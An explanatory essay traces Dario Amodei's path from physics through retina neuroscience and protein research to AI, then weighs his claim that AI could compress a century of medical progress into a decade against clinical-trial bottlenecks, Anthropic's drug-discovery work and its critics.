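Dario Amodei went to Princeton in 2006 to become a theoretical physicist. By 2011 he had written a doctoral thesis on nerve cells in the salamander eye, and in November 2014 he joined an AI group at the Chinese search company Baidu. He has said that his father's death helped turn him toward biology, and that the difficulty of biology later turned him toward AI. Papers and prize announcements record his research from those years, but there is much less evidence for his reasons, and most of it comes from his own memory.

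### From cosmology to neuroscience

As a teenager in San Francisco, Amodei cared about mathematics and physics and found the dot-com boom dull. He took classes at the University of California, Berkeley, while in high school, then studied physics for two years at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) before transferring to Stanford, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

In the 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei recalled spending his first few months at Princeton on cosmology. His father died around then, and Amodei began talking to people in his department who worked on biophysics, which applies physics to living things, and computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics to study how nerve cells process information. He then changed fields, hoping to do something about human illness.

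Bloomberg Businessweek puts the events in a different order. It says Amodei turned to the biological uses of physics after his undergraduate degree and moved to Princeton for a doctorate in biophysics. It doesn't mention a period of cosmology. If that is right, he may have chosen biology before his father died. Amodei's version is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and because the magazine gets the date of the death wrong. A document from the time, such as his application for the Hertz Fellowship he won in 2007, would be better evidence than either account.

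Amodei turned to biology without leaving the physics department. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei*, a profile of him as a former fellow, lists his doctorate as one in physics, while Amodei calls it biophysics on his website. His adviser, William Bialek, was a physicist who studied living systems. Neurotree's *Dario Amodei*, an entry in a database of academic mentors, also lists Michael Berry, whose laboratory studied the retina.

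Other physicists had also moved into biology. Stephanie Palmer, a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience at Princeton when Amodei was a student there, had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Oxford, according to the University of Chicago's *Stephanie Palmer*.

### Recording a whole patch of retina

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through other layers to the ganglion cells, whose long fibers form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells send information to the brain as spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. A researcher who could record every ganglion cell in one patch would therefore have all the signals the eye sends the brain about one part of the scene.

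In 2012 the Princeton group's paper *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina* described how to come close to this. Marre and Amodei were its lead authors and contributed equally. Earlier work had shown that two ganglion cells in a salamander carry overlapping information if they lie within about 0.2 millimeters of each other. A circle with that radius contains about 200 ganglion cells, so the group had to record roughly that many neighboring cells at once.

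They built a chip with 252 electrodes, spaced 30 micrometers apart in a square grid 0.45 millimeters on a side. They made the electrodes from a transparent conductor so they could also photograph the cells above the chip. Then they took retinas from five young tiger salamanders, pressed a piece of each against a grid and kept it alive in an oxygenated salt solution while they showed it images. Each electrode measured the voltage 10,000 times a second, so the whole chip took about 2.5 million measurements a second.

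Berry's laboratory already had a chip with the same spacing but only 30 electrodes. *Recording spikes from a large fraction of the ganglion cells in a retinal patch* reported in 2004 that this chip could detect all or nearly all of the cells above it. But the chip was too small to cover a whole group of cells with overlapping information. The new chip had more than eight times as many electrodes and covered a proportionally larger area. Researchers elsewhere had also used large arrays but had recorded only one or two types of ganglion cell completely.

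According to Big Technology, Amodei was so dissatisfied with existing ways of measuring the retina's signals that he co-invented a better sensor. The profile does not identify the sensor, but the description best fits the 252-electrode chip. It could also be a device for recording from inside single cells. The Hertz Foundation credits him with new devices for recording both inside and outside cells, and an unofficial copy of his CV on Lessie AI uses "co-invented" for the one that records inside them.

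Sensors have improved a lot since then. In 2017, *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reported spikes on 34,187 electrodes under a mouse retina, about 136 times as many electrodes as the Princeton chip had.

### Working out which cell fired

An electrode's voltage doesn't directly show which cell produced it, because each electrode picks up several cells and a single spike reaches several electrodes. Neighboring cells also often fire together, so their signals add up. Spike sorting is the task of assigning spikes to cells, and *Fast, Scalable, Bayesian Spike Identification for Multi-Electrode Arrays* describes it as a bottleneck for anyone using large arrays.

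The group's program first flagged every moment at which the voltage on any electrode dipped by more than six times the usual noise. It put similar events into groups and took the typical shape of each group as a template. A template shows how one cell's spike appears on all 252 electrodes over 6.5 milliseconds. The program then treated the whole recording as a sum of templates plus noise:

s(t) = Σ aᵢⱼ wⱼ(t − tᵢ) + e(t)

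Here s(t) is the recorded signal, wⱼ is the template for cell j, tᵢ is the time of a possible spike and e(t) is the noise. The size of the spike relative to cell j's average is aᵢⱼ, which is zero if cell j did not fire at time tᵢ and close to 1 if it did.

The program found these numbers by picking the template that best matched the signal, subtracting it and searching what was left for the next match. This let it separate two overlapping spikes whose combined shape resembled neither cell's template. Researchers still had to check the results and typically split about a fifth of the templates by hand. Most recordings took a night to process on a cluster of 416 processors.

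To test the program, Marre and colleagues added artificial spikes to real recordings at known times. The program missed or falsely detected fewer than 2.5 percent of the spikes when the signals were as strong as those of 93 percent of the cells. They also dyed the ganglion cells and counted them under a microscope. Their best recording had 242 dyed cells and 228 templates, which suggests they had recorded 94 percent of the cells in the patch. Another recording captured about 80 percent, so the word "complete" in the paper's title describes the best case.

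Because the group had recorded nearly every cell, they could study how the retina divides its work. They found that about 63 ganglion cells responded to each point in the scene, close to the 2004 estimate of 60. About 8 percent of the cells had no measurable receptive field, the part of the scene to which a cell responds, but they responded reliably to a film of a fish tank. A researcher recording a few cells at a time could easily have dismissed them as faulty.

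### What the cells did together

The group also used the recordings to ask whether ganglion cells act independently. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues analyzed up to 120 cells responding to films of fish and water plants. Amodei was the third author. The group divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and scored each cell +1 if it fired in a window and −1 if it did not.

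A group of 120 cells has 2¹²⁰ possible patterns, more than a trillion trillion trillion. Nearly two hours of recording contain fewer than 360,000 windows, so researchers can't estimate how likely each pattern is by counting how often it occurs.

Instead, the group measured how often each cell fired, how strongly each pair was correlated and how often any given number of cells fired in the same window. They then looked for the most random set of probabilities that still matched these measurements. This approach, the maximum entropy method, adds as few assumptions as possible. It gives each pattern σ the probability

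P(σ) = (1/Z) exp[Σ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + V(Σ σᵢ)]

In this formula, hᵢ sets how readily cell i fires, and Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly cells i and j tend to fire together or apart. V depends only on how many cells fire at once, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For 120 cells the model has about 7,400 adjustable numbers, including 7,140 values of Jᵢⱼ, one for each pair of cells.

Without V, this is the equation physicists use for a magnet, with atoms that point up or down in place of cells that fire or stay silent. A student trained in theoretical physics would already have known the mathematics.

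Tkačik and colleagues found that even in groups of 10 cells, the interactions were too strong to treat as small corrections to independent behavior. For 40 cells or more, a model based only on pairs failed, so they also needed V. Collective behavior did not require strong links between any two cells, because each of the 120 cells has 119 partners and many weak influences add up.

The activity fell into a small number of recurring clusters, and the other cells' activity often predicted what one cell was doing. A brain could in principle use this redundancy to correct a mistake by a single noisy cell. A 2016 study of about 150 cells, *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code*, supported the idea. When researchers repeated the same images, the clusters recurred much more reliably than the exact firing patterns.

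Amodei's thesis, *Network-Scale Electrophysiology*, combined the recording methods with the models. The Hertz Foundation (2012) gave it one of that year's three $5,000 thesis prizes. The foundation's announcement described a study of more than 200 cells in a patch half a millimeter on a side, with strong evidence that the network was near a critical point. In physics, a critical point is the boundary between two kinds of collective behavior, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism.

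Tkačik and colleagues acknowledged that such results were controversial. In 2014 the physicists David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta showed that similar statistics can arise when many cells respond to a shared, changing input, even if nothing has tuned the network to a critical point. The recordings and the finding that the cells act collectively don't depend on how that dispute ends.

### Proteins at Stanford and the limits of human understanding

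After Princeton, Amodei joined Parag Mallick's group at Stanford's medical school as a postdoctoral researcher. Big Technology reports that he studied proteins in and around tumors to detect metastatic cancer cells, the cells that spread a cancer through the body. The aim was to find biomarkers, molecules whose presence or amount indicates disease. This work was much more directly relevant to patients than his retina research.

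His main tool was mass spectrometry. Researchers cut the proteins in a sample into short pieces, give the pieces an electric charge and sort them by mass and charge. Software then identifies the proteins they came from, and much of Amodei's contribution was to that software. The CV on Lessie AI lists a technique that detected 25 percent more protein pieces in each run, and 14,000 lines of code for Skyline, a program that many protein laboratories use. These figures need confirmation from an official source.

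In a February 2026 interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei said he had begun to despair of people ever understanding the complexity of proteins. He explained that a cell can edit the instructions for one protein in several ways, attach chemical groups to the finished protein and combine it with other proteins. For example, if a gene produces three versions of a protein, each with ten places where the cell may or may not attach a phosphate group, there are 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, possible forms, before counting combinations with other proteins. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

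He had told Kantrowitz in 2025 that biology's problems felt "beyond human scale". He argued that understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, who often struggled to share and combine what they knew. AI seemed to him the only technology that could overcome these limits.

The argument is strongest when it describes how scattered knowledge is. No one can read every paper on even one common cancer, and a finding from one laboratory may be useful only when combined with a finding from another. But people have other ways to deal with this, including shared databases and common software such as Skyline, which lets laboratories analyze their data in the same way.

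People can solve a problem that no one person fully understands. Curing hepatitis C took 25 years and many separate teams, and no one had to understand all of the biology. The advance that Amodei describes against his father's disease also came long before AI could have replaced thousands of researchers. Later in the Kantrowitz interview, he made the point less strongly, calling the problems of biology "almost intractable without it, or at least too slow moving". The second description fits his father's case.

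### From Stanford to Baidu

Amodei became interested in AI as a practical tool after AlexNet, a neural network, won a major image recognition contest in 2012. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for about 85 percent of the photographs, compared with about 74 percent for the runner-up. Amodei told Kamath that such systems had something in common with the brain but could grow larger, and might one day learn tasks like biology.

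This was a big leap in 2012, when the evidence came from labeling photographs. But Amodei was better placed than most biologists to make it, because he had spent years modeling real networks of nerve cells. The mathematics he used was related to the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that also influenced artificial neural networks.

AI research needed far more computing power than most universities could afford, so Amodei looked to industry. According to Big Technology, he considered starting a company and then leaned toward Google. But Andrew Ng, a Stanford researcher with a $100 million budget to build an AI group at Baidu, contacted him, and he applied to join it.

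The Baidu team was unsure what to do with an applicant from biology. Greg Diamos, an early member, read code Amodei had written at Stanford, concluded he must be an exceptionally good programmer, and urged the others to hire him. So the protein research gave Amodei a reason to want AI and the skill that got him a job in it.

At Baidu he worked on speech recognition, which was not directly connected with disease. His medical reason for joining makes sense only if he expected methods that worked for speech to be useful in biology later. He has since described the move that way, but his choice of employer also depended on money, computers and an invitation from Ng.

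### How much the loss explains

Amodei told Kantrowitz that his father's death was "one of the things" that convinced him to go into biology. When Kantrowitz asked whether Amodei's career had been an attempt to spare others the same experience, he answered, "I think that's a piece of it." Big Technology goes further, suggesting that he has in some ways devoted the rest of his life to addressing the loss.

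The retina is an odd choice for someone determined to cure disease. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Michael J. Berry II*, Berry says his laboratory aims to read the messages in ganglion cell spikes and describe the retina's computations mathematically. He does not mention treating blindness or any other illness. Palmer told Kantrowitz that Amodei "wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist" and was more interested in understanding every cell in a complete population than in the eye itself.

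Her description fits a physicist looking for a system simple enough to understand, and Amodei might have chosen the retina for that reason even if his father had lived. But he was new to biology, and people in his department could teach him about the retina. He then moved to cancer proteins, which brought him closer to patients. He has been a vegetarian since childhood and disliked cutting up salamanders, but he told Bloomberg Businessweek that he did it because he wanted to solve problems of "biology, human health". The whole path from cosmology to cancer supports his account better than the retina work alone.

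His interest in AI probably began before any of this. Daniela Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that her brother first became interested in it in college, when he read *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book came out in September 2005, less than a year before he graduated. In it, Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 and argued that technology would overcome disease and aging. Amodei could have gotten the idea that AI might lead to cures from Kurzweil, years before he encountered the complexity of proteins at Stanford.

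After reading Kurzweil's book, he chose cosmology rather than AI. Neural networks were out of fashion then and gave him little reason to change course. He probably became familiar with the idea of AI through Kurzweil and began to see it as practical because of AlexNet.

Amodei also had ordinary reasons to leave academic science. He found laboratory work slow, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Berry considered him the most talented graduate student he had ever had, but told Kantrowitz that Amodei's emphasis on technology and teamwork made him a poor fit for a system that rewards individual achievement. Berry imagined that Amodei was used to a life in which "whenever he did something, people would stand up and clap", and that Princeton was different. A proud, impatient student with a gift for programming might well have moved to an AI company in 2014 even if his father had not died.

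Amodei may also remember his plans as simpler than they were. He told Kamath in 2026 that he had been aiming to become a professor until AI drew him into industry. But in November 2012, two years before he joined Baidu, the Hertz Foundation wrote that he had strong entrepreneurial tendencies and hoped to start a company within a few years. He may have been considering both careers, but the difference is a reason for caution about the parts of the story that rest on his memory alone, namely the months of cosmology, the conversations with biophysicists and the influence of his father's death on his decision.

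The strongest outside support for that influence comes from Jade Wang, Amodei's former girlfriend, who told Kantrowitz that the death had shaped the course of Amodei's life. Kantrowitz said that other people who had known Amodei over the years described his father's illness as having a big impact. Wang knew Amodei around the time he was finishing at Princeton and working at Stanford, well before he had a company to promote, so he is unlikely to have invented the motive for Anthropic's benefit. But she met him after he had changed fields, so she didn't see him make the decision.

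## Whether AI could shorten the wait for a cure

The treatment came a few years too late for Dario Amodei's father. In his Nasdaq speech, Amodei used his father's death to argue that if AI working with people can fit a century of medical progress into a decade, treatments will arrive sooner and fewer families will miss one by a few years. He qualified the claim, Open Magazine reported, by saying that there were only early results so far and that trials would still take time.

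Human trials are the more serious limit. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. If AI speeds up only the work before those trials, patients will wait less than they do now, but still much more than a tenth as long.

### How Amodei arrives at tenfold

The idea of fitting a century of progress into a decade comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

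He then borrows a question from economics, asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are limited. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps only until something else runs short. In medicine, cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Good data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws rightly restrict what researchers can do to people. Amodei concludes that a project such as a cancer cure may take a minimum amount of time that no amount of intelligence can reduce, although he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time.

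His optimism depends on how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects that few people believed in. Most also don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

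Amodei guesses that AI could speed up progress tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't go higher because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. To get 100 years of progress in one year, researchers would need animal studies and new instruments to work at the first attempt. In a later interview, which Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO* summarizes, he again argued that AI should carry out the whole scientific process and that real-world constraints limit how much intelligence can add.

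CRISPR, his main example of a late discovery, only partly supports his argument. Amodei writes that scientists knew of it from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. In 1987, a Japanese team found a strange repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew what it did. Researchers connected it with viruses in 2005, confirmed by experiment in 2007 that it protects bacteria from them, and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. Cleverer people might have saved years, especially before 2005, but some of the work had to happen in order.

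Hepatitis C fits his view of tools better, because drug companies could test large numbers of compounds only after a German team got the virus's RNA to copy itself in cells in 1999. But the cure for most American patients didn't come until 2014.

### What he has changed since 2024

Amodei still uses the tenfold estimate. He has changed when the clock starts and, at least once, how much he promises.

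In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Puri (2026), in *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, still reported a range of 5 to 10 years in August 2026, with testing, trials and regulation as hurdles. On 10 November, in a video Anthropic released for investors in its IPO, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Can AI cure cancer?* EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the essay had made the timeline conditional on powerful AI. He may now consider that condition met, or nearly met, but he does not say so in the quoted remarks.

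In the essay, Amodei also predicted different outcomes for the four diseases, with exceptions that the phrase "relics of the past" leaves out. He expected AI to eliminate most cancer, though some rare and difficult kinds would persist. He expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He predicted better treatment for heart disease and thought most mental illness could probably be cured.

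Even a century of progress at the present pace might not make cancer a thing of the past. Amodei notes in the essay that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and suggests that AI could bring reductions of 95 percent or more. At 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by 87 percent in 100 years (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not repeat.

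Nine days after the video came out, Amodei told the Nasdaq audience only that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. This claim is much closer to the one in the essay, and he did not predict the end of any particular disease.

### The rate of discovery and the wait

Amodei's tenfold estimate is about the rate of discovery, meaning the number of advances a field makes each year. His father's story is about the wait for a treatment, from the start of research until it reaches a patient.

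Suppose discovery takes 5 years and trials take 7. The wait is 12 years. If AI makes discovery s times faster and trials do not change, the wait becomes

5/s + 7

If discovery is ten times faster (s = 10), the wait is 0.5 + 7, or 7.5 years. Cutting the whole wait tenfold would have brought it to 1.2 years. Patients would still wait 7 years if discovery were instant.

| Discovery (years) | Trials (years) | Wait (years) | Wait compared with today's |
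|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12 | Same |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 times shorter |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 times shorter |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 times shorter |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 times shorter |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 10 times shorter |

The delay also affects how much progress patients would notice within the decade. Suppose a field produces one successful treatment a year, and AI immediately raises the rate of discovery to ten a year. For the first seven years, patients still get only the treatments that were already in trials, one a year, and for the last three they get ten a year. They receive 37 new treatments over the decade instead of 10, but researchers have discovered 100, and 70 of those are still in trials. The example assumes that hospitals can run ten times as many trials, which would be impossible in a rare disease with few patients.

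In the first example, AI saves 4.5 years, slightly more than the "three or four" that Amodei believes separated his father's death from the better treatment. So a much smaller improvement than tenfold could have been enough for Riccardo, if it came early enough. By Amodei's dates, the cure rate rose in about 2009 or 2010. If the new treatment spent the typical seven years in human testing, it entered its first trial in 2002 or 2003, while Riccardo was still alive. Faster discovery after that could not have helped him. He would have needed AI to speed up the research years earlier, or a shorter trial, or a place in one. The same is true of any patient who dies while the treatment they need is in trials.

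More discoveries can also shorten the wait by letting companies test more drugs at once. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so the wait for a cure often includes several failed attempts. If each drug has a 10 percent chance of working, testing ten different drugs at the same time instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 10 percent to 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This is the best argument that faster discovery would help patients even if no trial gets shorter. The argument is weaker when all ten drugs rest on the same theory, because they may all fail for the same reason.

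### What would have to change in trials

Amodei argues in the essay that trials and approval go much faster when a drug works really well. He admits that bureaucracy causes some of the delay in trials, but he blames much of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so investigators need very large studies to be sure it has any effect.

The statistics support him. To compare two cure rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

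7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 7.85 in the formula, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Testing a new drug that raises the cure rate from 50 to 55 percent then takes about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate from 50 to 95 percent, as Amodei says happened with his father's disease, the trial needs about 12 per group, though an exact calculation for such small groups would add a few. A company that enrolls 20 patients a month would need 13 years to fill the first trial and about five weeks to fill the second.

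But regulators also want to know whether a drug is safe. Investigators must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. If they treat only 12, they have a 1 percent chance. A dying patient may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it would be reckless to accept it for a pill that millions of healthy people will take to prevent Alzheimer's.

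Even the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, which worked very well and had quick trials, took about six years to get from the laboratory to approval.

Amodei's example of a faster trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. That approval was an emergency authorization, and the first vaccine didn't receive full US approval until August 2021. Conditions were also unusual. Governments paid for doses before they knew the results, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the virus was so common that cases built up within months. Even so, Pfizer needed a large trial to test a vaccine that prevented about 95 percent of cases. It enrolled more than 43,000 people, and only 170 of them had caught the disease by the final analysis.

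Amodei concludes from this example that a drug that works could realistically take about a year from start to finish. In the earlier calculation, a year of trials and half a year of discovery would make the wait 1.5 years. Cutting trials from seven years to one would save six years, while making discovery ten times faster would save 4.5. For patients, his prediction therefore depends more on the one-year trial, which he supports with a single emergency, than on the tenfold estimate, which he argues for at length.

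In slow diseases, a one-year trial would also need a quicker measure of success. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's perfectly, investigators would have to wait to see who developed the disease. In hepatitis C, the blood test for cure solved this problem. AI might help find similar early signs for other diseases, as well as cell and animal tests that better predict what a drug will do in people. Amodei hopes for both. Researchers would still have to check the early signs against what eventually happens to patients, and in a slow disease the first check would take years.

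Administration is the other part of his answer. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that the company's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", according to Constantin. If a drug goes through three stages of trials and each report takes four months, perfect automation saves one year of the seven. The real saving would probably be smaller, because companies often plan the next stage while they finish the last report. AI could save more time by finding patients. A trial that needs 1,000 people and enrolls 20 a month takes more than four years to fill, and doubling the enrollment rate would save about two years. Neither change makes the treatment work faster or shortens the follow-up after the last patient joins.

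### Evidence so far

The most advanced test of the whole argument is rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works in patients, 71 people took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. On average, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could forcibly breathe out 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is promising but not conclusive, because each group had fewer than 20 patients.

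Insilico has said it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021. Five years later, it still needs a successful Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. Such trials in this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, so with time for enrollment and approval, human testing is unlikely to take much less than the typical seven years. One drug can't establish an average, and lung scarring takes time to measure. But so far rentosertib looks like the second row of the table, with fast discovery followed by trials of the usual length.

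International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set up a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for experiments on biological materials. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said that the final test in biology is "still and will be for a while in real lab work". A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but Anthropic plans preclinical research, the work before human testing, on diseases that drug companies neglect because they offer little profit. It intends to stay out of clinical trials, the longest part of the wait.

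In October Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He took a possible treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months, according to *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Anthropic expects the first human trial of a Mithril treatment in late 2028 at the earliest.

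That is impressive for one person, but it implies about three and a half years from idea to first patient, well short of a tenfold improvement on the five years in the example. If testing then took seven years, the treatment would arrive in late 2035, just within the decade Amodei spoke of at the Nasdaq. It might come sooner, because trials in rare diseases can be smaller and quicker, or it might fail, as most treatments that work in mice do.

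Anthropic published results from several partner companies on the day it announced the purchase. The table gives the main ones, as 刘 reports them.

| Company | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning genes for CAR-T, a therapy that alters immune cells to attack cancer | One genetic segment about 70% shorter; about 10 times as many receptors on the cells |
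| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies | 35,000 candidate designs in about a month |
| BigHat Biosciences | Designing and testing variants of molecules | 1,010 variants in about 10 weeks; some bound their targets several times as strongly |
| Enveda | Checking a 1,061-page manufacturing file | Human review time cut from over 25 hours to under 3 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Comparing plans for early trials | No time saving given |

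Only Enveda's result, reported in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026), compares the time taken with that of the old method. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and suggested seven more. But the saving was about 22 hours, or three working days, on one document. A company would need more than 80 such savings, one after another, to bring a drug forward by a year, and many of these tasks happen while something else is holding up the drug.

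The design results are promising in a different way, because a better molecule could make a trial smaller or more likely to succeed. But a molecule that binds its target more strongly may do nothing for a patient, and 刘 cautions that the results don't yet show that AI raises success rates in trials. Ellis-Taitt (2026) notes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that drug companies can act on such early gains before a trial result. This explains why they are buying the tools before anyone knows whether the tools lead to more cures.

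Bristol Myers Squibb's use of Claude could matter most, though it has the least evidence. If Claude can help a company predict that a trial will fail, the company can test something better and spare patients years of waiting. Nobody will know how accurate those predictions are until the trials finish.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results. It published them the same week it filed for its IPO. Anthropic said in the filing that nine of the ten largest drug companies were customers and that each had paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) described curing diseases as part of the company's plan for growth and profit.

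### What drug developers and economists say

The investor video drew far more criticism than the Nasdaq speech. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, reported that the drug company's chief executive also objected. Marcus added that cancer is more than one disease and called the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who said that making such a claim in a pitch to investors reeked "of desperation".

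The strongest objection is about trials. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that drug executives think AI cannot bypass development, trials and approval. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review made the same argument and added that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had raised $5 billion in November but had not begun any human trials. These are strong reasons to doubt that four groups of diseases will disappear within a decade, but weaker reasons to doubt the hope in the Nasdaq speech, because a family that misses a cure by three years needs it only three years sooner.

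Some developers think designing molecules is no longer the main obstacle to new drugs. An employee of XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI and robots to develop drugs, told 刘 that making, testing and validating the molecules is harder. The employee also said AI companies lack the private experimental data they need, and recommended working with specialists that have laboratories. XtalPi is one of those specialists and would benefit if AI companies followed this advice, but Kauderer-Abrams's remark about laboratory work is consistent with it.

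Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, takes a more moderate view. He said the company already uses AI "for everything", including summaries of thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs that it can successfully test in late-stage studies, and he said AI was helping gradually, but "this isn't solved in a day by AI". If Pfizer meets that goal, fewer attempts will fail, so some patients will get a treatment years earlier even if each trial takes as long as before.

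The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a general version of this objection in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. They argued that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can hold back growth, however fast everything else improves. In the 12-year example, those tasks are the trials. Amodei's essay acknowledges a similar concern from the economist Tyler Cowen, that social obstacles or a lack of real-world data might leave even superhuman AI with little to add. Amodei replies that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct experiments as well as analyze data. His reply answers the claim that AI will add very little, but it does not show that the total wait will fall tenfold.

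Drug development does not yet appear to be getting cheaper. The consulting firm Deloitte studied 20 large drug companies and estimated that the average cost of bringing one drug from discovery to market rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025, Liu reports. The companies' expected annual return rose from 5.9 to 7 percent, but without the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs it would have been only 2.9 percent. Much of the development money paid for research and trials that began before current AI systems existed, so the figures don't show whether AI will eventually make drugs cheaper or faster to develop.

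Amodei is also more optimistic than the record justifies about whether patients get drugs once they are approved. He writes in the essay that new medicines generally reach the people who need them, but only about a fifth of people with hepatitis C have received the drugs that cure it.

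## How the same story serves both urgency and caution

Dario Amodei has told the story of his father's death in support of both urgency and caution about AI, two positions that seem to conflict. In July 2025 he used it to show that he understood the harm of delay and that his warnings about AI didn't come from indifference. In November 2026 he told it in a speech where he also promised to hold AI back for as long as safety required. But if a few years' delay in finding a cure leads to deaths, so does slowing down the technology that might find the next one. Amodei can hold both positions only if he believes that slowing down prevents more harm than it causes.

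### The doomer dispute

In his interview with Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei went straight from his father's death to his critics. He said he wanted everyone to have the benefits of AI "as soon as possible" and understood their urgency better than almost anyone. That was why he got "very angry when people call me a doomer", a dismissive label for someone thought to expect disaster from AI and want to stop its progress. In The Singju Post's transcript, he adds that people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter have no "humanistic sense of the benefit of the technology" and lack the moral credibility to call him a doomer.

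The story is a good answer to a charge about his motives, because a man whose father died shortly before the cure rate rose has an obvious reason to want faster medicine. But he could care about patients and still overestimate the danger of AI, so the story isn't evidence that his warnings are correct. He also had little basis for judging what his opponents cared about. Some of them may have lost a parent to a disease that is now curable, and may want faster AI for that reason.

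Kantrowitz then raised a different accusation, from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That June, Huang had told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In Kantrowitz's version, Amodei believed only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

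He answered that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's published rules on the safety measures it must have as its models become more powerful. Anthropic published the first one, and Amodei said employees at other companies who wanted such a policy could then point to it when making the case to their own leaders. He said Anthropic also publishes safety research that rivals can use, even when keeping it secret would give it a commercial advantage.

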